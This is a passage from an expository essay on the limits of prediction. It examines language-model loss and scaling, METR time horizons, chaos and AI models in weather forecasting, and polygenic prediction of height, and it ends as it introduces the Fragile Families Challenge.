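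Many developers no longer follow Hoffmann's recipe of 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that developers train small models on far more text because small models are cheap to run. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 14 trillion tokens takes as much training compute as Chinchilla, and by Besiroglu's formula its loss is only 0.06 nats higher. It would take about a tenth as much compute to run.

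### Where the remaining loss lies

The average loss over all tokens hides large differences between them. A model that already gives the correct word "Paris" a probability of 99.9% can barely improve on that token, but its loss on the next line of a proof may still be far above the minimum possible. This is consistent with the theory in *Effective Frontiers*, in which further improvement comes only from rarer patterns that the model has not yet learned, although the theory is not based on measurements of individual tokens.

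Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on computer code, 0.48 on court opinions, 0.87 on film subtitles and 1.03 on chat logs. Its loss was 11% lower than Gopher's on code but only 3% lower on web pages.

Its highest loss, 1.11, was on computer-generated mathematics problems. The questions contain numbers that a program picked at random, which no predictor could guess. Each problem has one correct answer that follows from the question, so the lowest possible loss on the answer is zero. The average loss is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can still improve where accuracy matters.

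Gwern Branwen's pronoun example showed that the most important mistakes may add little to the average loss. Suppose one token in a hundred determines whether a piece of reasoning is correct, and training raises the probability of the right token there from 37% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls from 1 nat to 0.1, but the average over the whole text falls by only 0.009 nats, less than 0.5% of Chinchilla's loss.

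For the same reason, a lower average loss does not guarantee a better score on a particular test. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every kind of text tested, but it did worse in four of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and no better in two others. In college mathematics, Chinchilla scored 32% and Gopher 37%, though the subject has only about 100 questions, so chance could explain a gap of that size. Over the whole exam, Chinchilla led by more than seven percentage points, as expected from its lower loss.

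### Small errors over long tasks

Small improvements in accuracy can also have a large effect on long tasks. If a model's error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, the length of task it can complete half the time doubles from 69 steps to 138, according to a formula from Sinha and colleagues. Its score on a test of single steps would rise only from 99% to 99.5%.

The formula assumes a constant error rate, which did not hold in the running-sum experiments of Sinha and colleagues. At each turn, the model had to look up a word in a list and add its number to the total. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50%. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

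To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. Even when that record was entirely correct, accuracy was lower at the hundredth turn than at the first, so length alone reduced accuracy. Adding errors to the record reduced it further. Errors in the record also made larger models less accurate, but not models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. By reasoning this way, GPT-5 could complete more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for the next best model tested in 2025.

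Evidence from ordinary prose is less encouraging. When a language model generates a long text, its word choices tend to become more random than those in human writing, and the quality falls. Cao (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that the larger ones accumulated this error at about the same rate as the smaller ones. A common remedy is to stop the model from choosing unlikely words, but this makes its predictions of human text worse. Cao proved that a method could in principle reduce the excess randomness without worsening those predictions, if it could predict how random the later text would become.

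The two results concern different kinds of task, since the running sum has one correct value at each step and a story has many acceptable continuations. A lower loss can make a model much more reliable at arithmetic without making its long passages of prose more coherent.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. Its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and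 harder tasks with checkable answers.

A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. If the formula for long tasks applied exactly, the error rate per step would have to fall by 90% a year. Lower loss on text is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because by either fit of the Hoffmann formula, cutting Chinchilla's excess loss by 90% would take hundreds of thousands or even millions of times the compute. Training on tasks with checkable answers, writing out reasoning and correcting mistakes can all lengthen the horizon without a matching fall in the loss on text.

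METR's time horizon trend is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR had left out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

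Tenfold increases in the time horizon are also not all equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of a rapid rise in the horizon could come from crossing a range where longer tasks are only slightly harder.

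Horizons may also be much shorter in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap suggests that success on well-defined test tasks carries over only partly to messier work. It does not show that METR's own measurements are wrong, because the estimates are extrapolated from another measure of ability.

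### When answers can be checked

A correct proof or a working program can be written in many ways, so a model that predicts the exact words of a particular proof has a noise floor well above zero. If the model only has to produce a valid proof, any correct wording counts as a success, and the best possible error rate is close to zero for any problem the model can solve.

Developers can also use checking to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. A program can run code or verify a mathematical answer, so developers can repeat this millions of times without a person judging each attempt. The reward depends on whether the answer works, not on whether it matches somebody's wording.

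A checker also helps after training. If a model solves a problem on 20% of independent attempts, ten attempts will include at least one success 89% of the time, and the checker can pick it out. This doesn't work for ten forecasts of tomorrow's weather, because nobody can check them until tomorrow.

Progress has been weaker where success is harder to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests from METR's November report. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. Weak results on such tasks could be due to a shortage of reliable feedback rather than a nearby noise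 floor, in which case better ways of judging the work might restart progress.

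## Forecasting the weather

Estimates of the noise floor for text come mostly from extending fitted curves. For weather, there is also evidence from physics, which explains why forecasts get worse the further ahead they go and suggests roughly how far they could ever reach.

A forecast starts from an analysis, the best available estimate of the state of the atmosphere at one moment. Weather agencies assemble it from satellites, ground stations, balloons, ships and aircraft. A model then calculates, step by step, how that state will change. The analysis always contains some error, which grows as the forecast runs, so the noise floor rises with lead time (the time between the analysis and the moment being forecast). At long enough lead times, the analysis no longer helps, and the best single forecast is the long-run average for the place and date.

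### How errors grow

The atmosphere is chaotic: two nearly identical states drift apart, and while the gap between them is small it grows exponentially. Suppose errors double every 1.5 days, and a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches a certain size. If the initial error is 1/64 of that size, it takes six doublings, or nine days, to get there. Halving the initial error adds one more doubling, so the forecast lasts 10.5 days. In general,

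useful lead time = 1.5 days × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

Halving the initial error always adds 1.5 days of lead time, and cutting it tenfold adds about five. Further gains get harder, but a small enough initial error would make any lead time possible.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features of the atmosphere grow faster than errors in large ones, because a thunderstorm develops in hours and a large low-pressure system over days. The small errors then spread to larger scales. Finer observations leave only the smallest errors, but those grow fastest, so each further refinement extends the forecast by less.

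Suppose an error takes five days to spread from features 500 km across to features 1,000 km across. In the standard theory of turbulence, each halving of size cuts this time to about 63%, so the step from 250 to 500 km takes 3.1 days and the step from 125 to 250 km takes 2 days. Observing everything down to about 31 km would keep the 1,000 km features predictable for 12.2 days. Five more halvings, down to 1 km, would add only 1.2 days. All further halvings together would add about three hours, so these features could never be predicted more than 13.5 days ahead.

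The usual figure of two weeks is older than Lorenz's argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz's 1969 model left out some processes that drive real weather, as he later acknowledged. Newer simulations give somewhat later limits. One study found that cutting initial errors to a tenth of their current size would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Other researchers ran a detailed model twice from almost identical states and found limits of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. These estimates all assume that errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere.

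### What more computing power bought

Conventional forecasting models divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve the equations of physics for each one. Smaller boxes capture more detail, but doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) shrank its boxes from 210 km wide in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. Forecasters also run the model many times from slightly different starting states to see how far the results spread. This set of runs, called an ensemble, can take 50 to 100 times as much computation as a single run.

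Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the temperature forecasts of the US weather agency NOAA with the power of its computers. Between 1972 and 2017, the average error three days ahead fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit. NOAA's computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The fitted relationship was similar at every lead time:

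| Lead time | Fall in error per tenfold increase in computing power | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.33 °F | 94% |
| 4 days | 0.35 °F | 90% |
| 5 days | 0.33 °F | 92% |
| 6 days | 0.36 °F | 76% |
| 7 days | 0.30 °F | 73% |

An improvement of one degree therefore went with about a thousand times the computing power. By the same fits, NOAA's computers became about 700 times more powerful in the time it took five-day forecasts to become as good as three-day forecasts had been, which is roughly 27 times the computing power for each extra day. At the 48% annual growth that Thompson and colleagues report, this took about 17 years.

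Chaos may explain why the gains were so regular. If each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the initial error by the same factor, it adds the same number of days of useful forecast. Forecast error also rises fairly evenly from one day to the next, so each added day lowers the error by about the same number of degrees. *Pushing the complexity barrier* (2012) found a similar pattern in German records, where accuracy rose proportionally far less than computing power.

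The correlation does not isolate the effect of computers, because satellites and methods of analysis improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues argue that the link is causal because NOAA tests whether longer computation improves a forecast before it pays for faster machines. The trend also cannot stay linear forever, since about nine more tenfold increases in computing power would bring the three-day error to zero, which is impossible if the noise floor is above zero.

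### Models that learn from past weather

AI weather models learn from past weather data instead of solving physical equations. Most train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's weather over recent decades, which combines old observations with a physical model. The network receives the state of the atmosphere and learns to predict the state some hours later. To forecast ten days ahead, it repeatedly uses its own prediction as the next input.

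In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, which takes two weather states six hours apart and produces a single forecast in six-hour steps. Its successor, GenCast, produces an ensemble of forecasts. Such models can match or beat conventional ones on many measures, and once trained they often need only a single graphics chip to run.

This success surprised many meteorologists. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an older estimate that a purely data-driven forecast would need about 10^30 years of training data, but the networks were trained on about 40. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the archive for a day closely resembling today and copy what happened next. A network instead learns a general rule for how weather changes over a few hours, and can apply what it learned from one region to another.

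More training improves weather forecasts, at least short ones. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five model designs to predict the weather six hours ahead. For each design, loss fell as a power of the number of examples processed in training. The largest exponent was 0.51, for a model called Aurora, so ten times as many examples cut its loss by a factor of 3.2. Their formula has no constant for the noise floor. Leaving it out is reasonable for a six-hour forecast, where little of the error comes from chaos, but would not be for a ten-day forecast.

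Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, looked for the point where gains from more compute and data run out. They found that loss fell regularly up to a budget of 6 × 10^19 calculations, and extrapolated this trend to predict the losses of two larger runs, with 5 and about 38 times that compute. In both runs, the loss began to level off before it reached the predicted value.

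The researchers suspect that the models stalled because of the amount and resolution of the data. Their archive holds about 350,000 hourly snapshots, and the models had to go through the training years repeatedly. If they are right, more compute alone would not fix the stall. Nobody can collect decades of new weather data quickly, either.

But developers can add other kinds of measurement. In September, Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) announced a system that does this. Besides the usual analysis, WeatherNext 3 takes in the latest satellite data directly, so it can start a new forecast every hour. It also trains on readings from individual weather stations and on satellite estimates of rainfall. Its rainfall forecasts were significantly better than those of earlier global models, and its temperature forecasts had smaller errors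 even at stations left out of training. The system also has finer resolution and other changes besides the new inputs, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

### Why single forecasts blur

Suppose a storm will pass either 200 km north or 200 km south of a city, with equal probability. A forecast of the northern path will be either exactly right or 400 km out, so its expected squared error is 80,000 km². A forecast of a direct hit is certain to be wrong, but it will always be 200 km out, so it has a lower expected squared error of 40,000 km².

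A network trained to minimise squared error will average over possible outcomes in the same way, so sharp storms become weak and smeared on its ten-day forecast maps. Subramanian and colleagues note that training a network on several steps at once reduces its long-range errors but makes its forecasts smoother. At very long range, a forecast of realistic weather has twice the expected squared error of a forecast of the long-run average. Conventional models produce realistic weather, so they are at a disadvantage when forecasts are compared by squared error.

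Probability forecasts remove this bias. An ensemble can put half its storms to the north and half to the south, and a suitable score rewards it for doing so. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = average distance from the members to the outcome − half the average distance between two members

For the storm, the evenly split ensemble scores 200 − 100 = 100 km. A single forecast of either the northern path or the direct hit has an expected score of 200 km. As with the Brier score, lower is better, and forecasting the true probabilities gives the best average score.

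### Hurricanes

Google DeepMind's cyclone model, WeatherNext Cyclones, is trained on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Alet, Andersson and colleagues first tested it on general weather in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Nature, August 2026). Its probability forecasts beat those of ECMWF's conventional ensemble on 99.2% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, up to 15 days ahead. Its three-day forecasts were as accurate as the ensemble's forecasts with 26 hours less lead time, and at seven days the advantage was 30 hours.

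For cyclones, the model learned from about 20 terabytes of global weather data together with 10 megabytes of records on nearly 5,000 past storms. It generates random variations at each six-hour step to produce an ensemble, and predicts each storm's path, wind speed and size along with the surrounding weather. The average errors in a storm's position five days ahead, in 2023 and 2024, were:

| System | Position error |
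|---|---|
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 230 km |
| GenCast | 335 km |
| ECMWF ensemble | 370 km |

All three figures are for ensemble averages, so the comparison is fair. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that would have taken about a decade at the previous rate of progress.

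Wind speed is harder to forecast, and meteorologists had thought that predicting it required a very fine grid to simulate the storm's core. The new AI model's grid is about 28 km wide, yet its three-day wind forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, NOAA's specialised high-resolution model. The AI model's figure is an ensemble average, while HAFS issues a single forecast, so averaging may account for part of that gap.

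Even so, Alet and colleagues conclude that coarse weather data contain more information about storm strength than meteorologists had recognised. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports a similar result. A second network learns the typical errors of an existing AI forecast and corrects them, using only information already in that forecast. On storms from 2025, the corrected forecasts were comparable with the leading systems. Much of the remaining error in wind speed was therefore excess, so the slow progress was not a sign that forecasts had reached the noise floor.

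Outside tests support the results for storm paths. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau and Renard, 2026) found that DeepMind's approach gave better probability forecasts of position than ECMWF's ensemble for 90% of the 2025 storms tested, though it still had weaknesses in wind speed and in the spread of its ensemble. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the model predicted storm paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in the 2026 season up to early September.

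Plenty of error remains. One measure of skill at predicting sudden strengthening divides the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events. The new model raised this from just under 0.3 to 0.5, which still means one false alarm or miss for every correct warning. Conventional models remain useful. A weighted average of several of them beat the AI model on wind speed at longer lead times, and adding the AI model to that average improved it by 6% overall.

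Extra computing power also helps after training. The model can produce a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's AI chips, so the team increased the ensemble from 50 members to 1,000. A dangerous outcome with a 1% chance would appear in about ten members of the larger ensemble, but in none of the members of about 60% of 50-member ensembles. For people whose cost of protection is very low compared with the possible loss, the larger ensemble's seven-day forecasts of extreme wind were worth more than the smaller one's five-day forecasts.

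### Could useful forecasts reach a month ahead?

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit. They asked whether there was any starting state from which the model would have predicted the following weeks correctly, and searched for one with hindsight:

1. Run GraphCast for two days from the ERA5 analysis.
2. Compare the forecast with what happened, and calculate which small changes to the starting state would reduce the error.
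3. Make those changes and repeat many times.
4. Extend the forecast by three days and continue, up to 14 days or, in a smaller set of cases, 32.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The adjusted states cut the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In the runs optimised over 32 days, forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days. The adjustments were no larger than the errors that analyses typically contain.

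The method uses the weather it is supposed to predict, so these are not forecasts. In effect, it adds weeks of future weather to the inputs, which does not lower the noise floor for a forecaster without that information. Vonich and Hakim accept that nobody yet knows how to find such starting states in real time, but they claim that the states exist. If so, better observations could in principle extend forecasts well past two weeks.

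That depends on whether the adjusted states are closer to the truth or merely cancel GraphCast's mistakes. The researchers gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, and its four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of the difference could be because Pangu-Weather accepts only some of the adjusted variables, but much of the benefit seems specific to GraphCast.

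In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then left the starting state unchanged and made small corrections to GraphCast itself. This improved forecasts about as much as correcting the starting state had. Mixtures of the two kinds of correction worked equally well, so we can't tell which is right from a good fit to past weather. When they kept only the changes to the starting state that also helped Pangu-Weather, the gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64% to 10%. The resulting states may be closer to the truth, but this search also used hindsight.

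A more basic objection is that some AI models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz's argument rests. Tobias Selz and George Craig found this in Pangu-Weather in 2023, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues confirmed it for several other AI models. In physics-based simulations, the smallest errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so shrinking them further extends the forecast only slightly. In the AI models, small errors grow at the same rate whatever their size, as in the simple doubling example. Such a model has no finite horizon, so long-range skill within it is weak evidence against a limit in the real atmosphere.

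Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts followed the real atmosphere for a month, not another run of the same model. They could adjust only about 1.6% as many numbers as the forecast had to match, which makes a purely accidental fit less likely. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the training data leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables forecast them well but did not show the rapid error growth. Networks trained on all the variables at the finest time step showed it, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. The pattern was similar in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time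 steps. The 24-hour version stayed useful for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for only 2, but small errors in the one-hour version grew much more like those in physical simulations. The one-hour version also produced unrealistic fine detail, so some of its error growth may not reflect real physics.

On this account, a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small processes on large ones without simulating the small ones. It would therefore forecast more accurately than a more faithful model, but it would be poor evidence of how far ahead the weather can be predicted. The dispute matters little for today's forecasts, because errors as large as those in current estimates of the atmosphere's state grow at similar rates in both kinds of model. It would matter if observations became so precise that the smallest errors determined how far ahead forecasts could go.

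## Predicting height from DNA

Researchers still disagree about how far ahead the weather could be forecast, partly because their estimates depend on models of the atmosphere. By contrast, geneticists estimated the limit on how well common DNA differences could predict adult height before they had a good predictor. Predictions from a later study of more than five million people came close to that limit.

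People differ at millions of places in their DNA, called variants. Geneticists usually call a variant common if its rarer form makes up at least 1% of the copies in a population. Thousands of common variants affect height, each typically by a few millimetres at most. A polygenic score adds up their effects. For each variant, it multiplies the number of height-increasing copies a person carries (0, 1 or 2) by the estimated effect of one copy.

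Heritability is the share of the variance in height that genetic differences account for in a particular population. It would be lower in a population where childhood diets varied more. Geneticists usually count only genetic effects that add together, as the effects in a polygenic score do. A score based on the exact size of every such effect would have an R² equal to the heritability, which is therefore the highest R² such a score can reach.

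### Estimating the ceiling without a predictor

The traditional way to estimate heritability is to compare relatives. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If heights correlate at 0.9 in identical pairs and 0.5 in fraternal pairs, doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.8. This calculation assumes that both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings. Twin studies put the heritability of height at around 80%, according to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* (2025).

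That figure covers all genetic differences, including unmeasured ones. Geneticists can find the ceiling for measured variants alone by comparing strangers. Some pairs happen to have slightly more similar DNA than others, and how much more similar those pairs are in height shows how much of the variance the measured variants explain together. This method doesn't require knowing which variants matter, so it needs far fewer people than building an accurate score.

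Jian Yang and colleagues applied this method in 2010 and found that common variants account for about 45% of the variance in height, according to a meeting summary from NHGRI (2019), the US genome research institute. The specific variants geneticists had identified explained much less. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* (2022) reports that the first three large studies, with more than 50,000 people in total, found 54 relevant regions of DNA, which explained about 5% of the variance. A 2010 study of more than 180,000 people raised the count to 180 regions and the variance explained to about 10%.

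Yang's result implied that most of the shortfall came from variants whose effects were too small to pass strict statistical tests. If so, researchers would find them with larger samples.

### How accuracy grows with sample size

Daetwyler, Villanueva and Woolliams (2008), in *Accuracy of Predicting the Genetic Risk of Disease Using a Genome-Wide Approach*, had already worked out how quickly larger samples should help. Suppose researchers estimate the effects of M independent variants from N people, and scale height so that its variance is 1:

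1. The true genetic contribution to height has a variance of h², the heritability that the variants capture.
2. Each estimated effect adds an error variance of about 1/N to the score, so M of them add M/N.
3. The squared correlation between the score and the true genetic contribution is therefore h²/(h² + M/N).
4. Genes account for only a share h² of the variance in height, so multiplying by h² gives the score's R² for height itself:

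R² = h²/(1 + M/(N·h²))

The error term M/N has the same form as the excess for K separate coins. Neighbouring variants tend to pass from parent to child together, so M is the effective number of independent variants and is much smaller than the number measured. With h² = 0.5 and an illustrative M of 60,000, the formula gives:

| People | R² | Distance below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.227 | 0.273 |
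| 1 million | 0.446 | 0.054 |
| 10 million | 0.494 | 0.006 |

Increasing the sample from one million people to ten million removes 89% of the remaining shortfall but raises R² by less than five percentage points. The curve flattens because the score already captures most of what these inputs can predict about height.

The score reaches half its ceiling when N = M/h², which is 120,000 people here. A trait half as heritable would need twice as many.

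Daetwyler and colleagues checked the formula against simulated populations. In the main tests on traits that vary continuously, as height does, the predicted correlation between the score and the true genetic contribution was within about 4% of the simulated one. In one of their examples, a sample of 10,000 people gives a correlation of 0.71 when researchers know which 1,000 variants matter. The correlation falls to 0.10 when those variants are mixed with 99,000 irrelevant ones and the method treats them all alike.

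With the same values of h² and M, the formula gives an R² of 0.30 for 180,000 people, about three times what geneticists could explain in 2010. One reason for the gap is that the geneticists counted only variants that had passed the strict tests, while the formula assumes a score that uses all variants.

### Five million people

*A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) combined 281 studies with a total of 5.4 million participants. It tested about 1.4 million variants from a standard panel and found 12,111 with independent links to height. These lie in 7,209 segments that cover about 21% of the genome.

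The researchers then predicted the heights of people outside the study, after adjusting for age and sex. Among people of European ancestry, a score based on the 12,111 variants had an R² of about 0.40. A score using about 1.1 million variants from the panel reached 0.447, almost exactly the share that Yang's team had attributed to common variants 12 years earlier.

Two other results suggest that the search for common variants was nearly complete for Europeans. First, the 21% of the genome around the known variants accounted for essentially all the heritability that the panel could capture, while the segments around a random set of similar variants accounted for only about 27%. Second, when the European sample grew from 2.5 million to 4 million people, the number of variants found rose from 7,020 to 9,863, but the R² of the score based on them rose by less than 2.7 percentage points. The new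 variants had very small effects or lay close to ones already known.

The ceiling was easier to predict than the number of people needed to reach it. Earlier projections suggested that just over 3 million people would be enough to find 6,000 to 7,000 variants explaining more than 90% of the heritability from common variants. In practice, around 10,000 variants explained 80–90%. If the same projections are equally optimistic for other traits, explaining a similar share would take about 10 million people for inflammatory bowel disease, 35 million for schizophrenia and 50 million for body-mass index.

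### Other populations

The same scores worked much less well for people of other ancestries. R² was only about 0.10 to 0.20 with the 12,111 variants and 0.14 to 0.24 with the whole panel. Three quarters of the participants had mainly European ancestry, and analysing each group separately gave very different numbers of variants:

| Ancestry or ethnic group | Participants | Variants found |
|---|---|---|
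| European | 4,080,687 | 9,863 |
| East Asian | 472,730 | 918 |
| Hispanic | 455,180 | 1,511 |
| African | 293,593 | 453 |
| South Asian | 77,890 | 69 |

The biology of height seems broadly similar across these groups. The estimated effects of variants had correlations of 0.64 to 0.99 between groups, and the segments found in the combined study contained more than 90% of the common-variant heritability in every group. But a measured variant often has no effect itself and only marks a nearby unmeasured variant that does. Populations differ in how reliable these markers are and in how common the variants are. Yengo and colleagues estimate that these differences explain up to about 84% of the drop in accuracy between European and African ancestries.

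Much of the shortfall in accuracy for people of non-European ancestry is excess loss, and more European data does little to remove it. Adding 1.5 million Europeans raised R² by less than 1.3 percentage points for people of East Asian or African ancestry. Adding about a million participants from other ancestry groups raised R² by more than 3.4 points across ancestries.

A score trained on people of the same ancestry as those being tested can predict height better than one trained on a much larger sample of another ancestry. For people of African ancestry, the score trained on 293,593 participants of African ancestry, most of them African American, had an R² of 0.085. The score trained on 14 times as many Europeans had an R² of 0.059 in one test sample and 0.070 in another.

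### Neural networks

A polygenic score adds up the separate effects of genetic variants, so unlike a neural network, it cannot represent interactions, in which the effect of one variant depends on another. The usual estimates of heritability leave interactions out, so a network that learned them could in principle exceed the ceiling for additive scores.

In *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for such gains in up to 28 traits and diseases, using data on 125,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large health study. They trained each neural network twice, once normally and once with its nonlinear parts removed so that it could only add effects. The normal networks had a median R² about 7% higher than the linear versions, but only 93.2% of the median for published linear scores, even though the networks could use the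 weights from those scores.

The 7% advantage doesn't prove that interactions matter. In simulations where the true effects were purely additive, normal networks beat the restricted ones by 3.7%, probably because they made better use of correlations between neighbouring variants. When the researchers simulated a trait produced entirely by four-way interactions, the advantage was only about 10%. Additive models can capture much of the variation that interactions produce, so networks may gain little even from far more data. However, 21 of the 28 traits were cancers, which may have a different genetic basis from height.

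Deep learning did better in a test on height itself. *Modeling gene interactions in polygenic prediction via geometric deep learning* (2025) introduced PRS-Net, a network that explained 8.5% more of the variance in height than the methods it was compared with, among 41,028 people from the UK Biobank. This is a relative improvement, which would raise an R² of 0.40 to about 0.43. Deep learning has therefore beaten linear scores in some comparisons and lost in others, and its gains are too small to suggest that including gene interactions raises the limit on accuracy far above that of an additive model.

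### New inputs

Parents' heights are easy to add to the inputs. In 981 families, Yengo and colleagues found that the average height of the two parents predicted a child's adult height with an R² of 0.438, about as well as the best DNA score did. Combining the two raised R² to 0.552, above the 0.40 to 0.50 expected from common variants alone, because parents' heights reflect influences that the panel misses, such as rare variants. Unlike the parents' average, the DNA score can distinguish between siblings, and it explained about a third of the variance in height between them.

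Sequencing reads almost all of a person's DNA instead of checking selected places. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 40 million variants, some with a frequency as low as 0.01%, in the sequenced genomes of 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank. These variants captured a heritability of 0.709 for height, about 80% of the 0.882 estimated from relatives in the same study. The rest may come from still rarer variants, large rearrangements of DNA or parts of the genome missing from the standard reference. Interactions may also have inflated the family estimate.

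*Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (Hawkes, Wright and colleagues, 2026) found a similar total of 0.744, of which rare variants, those with a frequency below 1%, contributed only 0.084. That leaves about 0.66 for common variants, well above the earlier estimates of 0.40 to 0.50. Part of the rise in the ceiling therefore seems to come from common variants that the older panel covered poorly, although differences in method may also contribute.

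The contribution of rare variants is still uncertain. *A method to estimate the contribution of rare coding variants* (2024) put it at 0.219 for height, counting only variants in the parts of DNA that code for proteins. One possible source of error is that tall people tend to have children with other tall people, which can link height to variants that do not affect it. *Evaluating confounding in rare variant genome wide association studies* (2026) found that this was probably the main source of bias in rare-variant results for height. When Hawkes and colleagues divided variants into 17 frequency groups, the estimates added up to 1.005, which would leave no room for other influences. They attribute the excess mainly to inflated estimates for the rarest variants, and estimate that variants with a frequency below 0.01% actually contribute about 0.05.

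Some rare variants have large effects. Hawkes and colleagues found one that changes height by about 3.8 cm per copy, but only about one person in 3,600 carries it. Knowing about it greatly improves the prediction for a carrier but hardly changes R² for the population.

Learning such effects also takes more data. Suppose that adding rare variants raised h² from 0.5 to 0.6 but increased M tenfold, to 600,000. By the sample-size formula, R² would fall from 0.45 to 0.30 with one million people but rise from 0.49 to 0.55 with ten million. A method that gave rare variants little weight until the evidence for them improved could avoid the loss at one million. The rare variants that Wainschtein and colleagues identified explain on average only 11% of the rare-variant heritability across the 34 traits they studied.

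Measuring several million more Europeans on the old panel could therefore raise a score's R² by only about five percentage points, because 0.447 is already close to the ceiling for those inputs. Predictions that also use parents' heights have exceeded that ceiling, and sequencing has shown that DNA contains more information about height than the panel captures. For people of African ancestry, the common variants already on the panel could predict height much better than they do now, but that will take more data from African populations.

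## Predicting how people's lives turn out

Geneticists could estimate the limit on how accurately genes can predict height before they had a good predictor. Nobody has a comparable estimate for most other facts about a person's future, such as school grades, income or whether they will have a child. Researchers have looked for the limit by trying to predict these outcomes as well as they can. Their accuracy has mostly been low, and more data and more complex models have often improved it little. This is some of the strongest evidence that returns can flatten early.

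### The Fragile Families Challenge

US researchers have followed thousands of families with a child born in a large city between 1998 and 2000. They recruited a disproportionate number of unmarried parents, so the families are poorer on average than the general population. Parents, carers, teachers and eventually the children answered questions in rounds at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15.

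The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues turned this study into a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, and published the results in 2020. Teams received 12,942 variables covering birth to age 9 for 4,242 families. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes from age 15, including the child's grades and grit, the family's material hardship, and whether the main carer had lost a job. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

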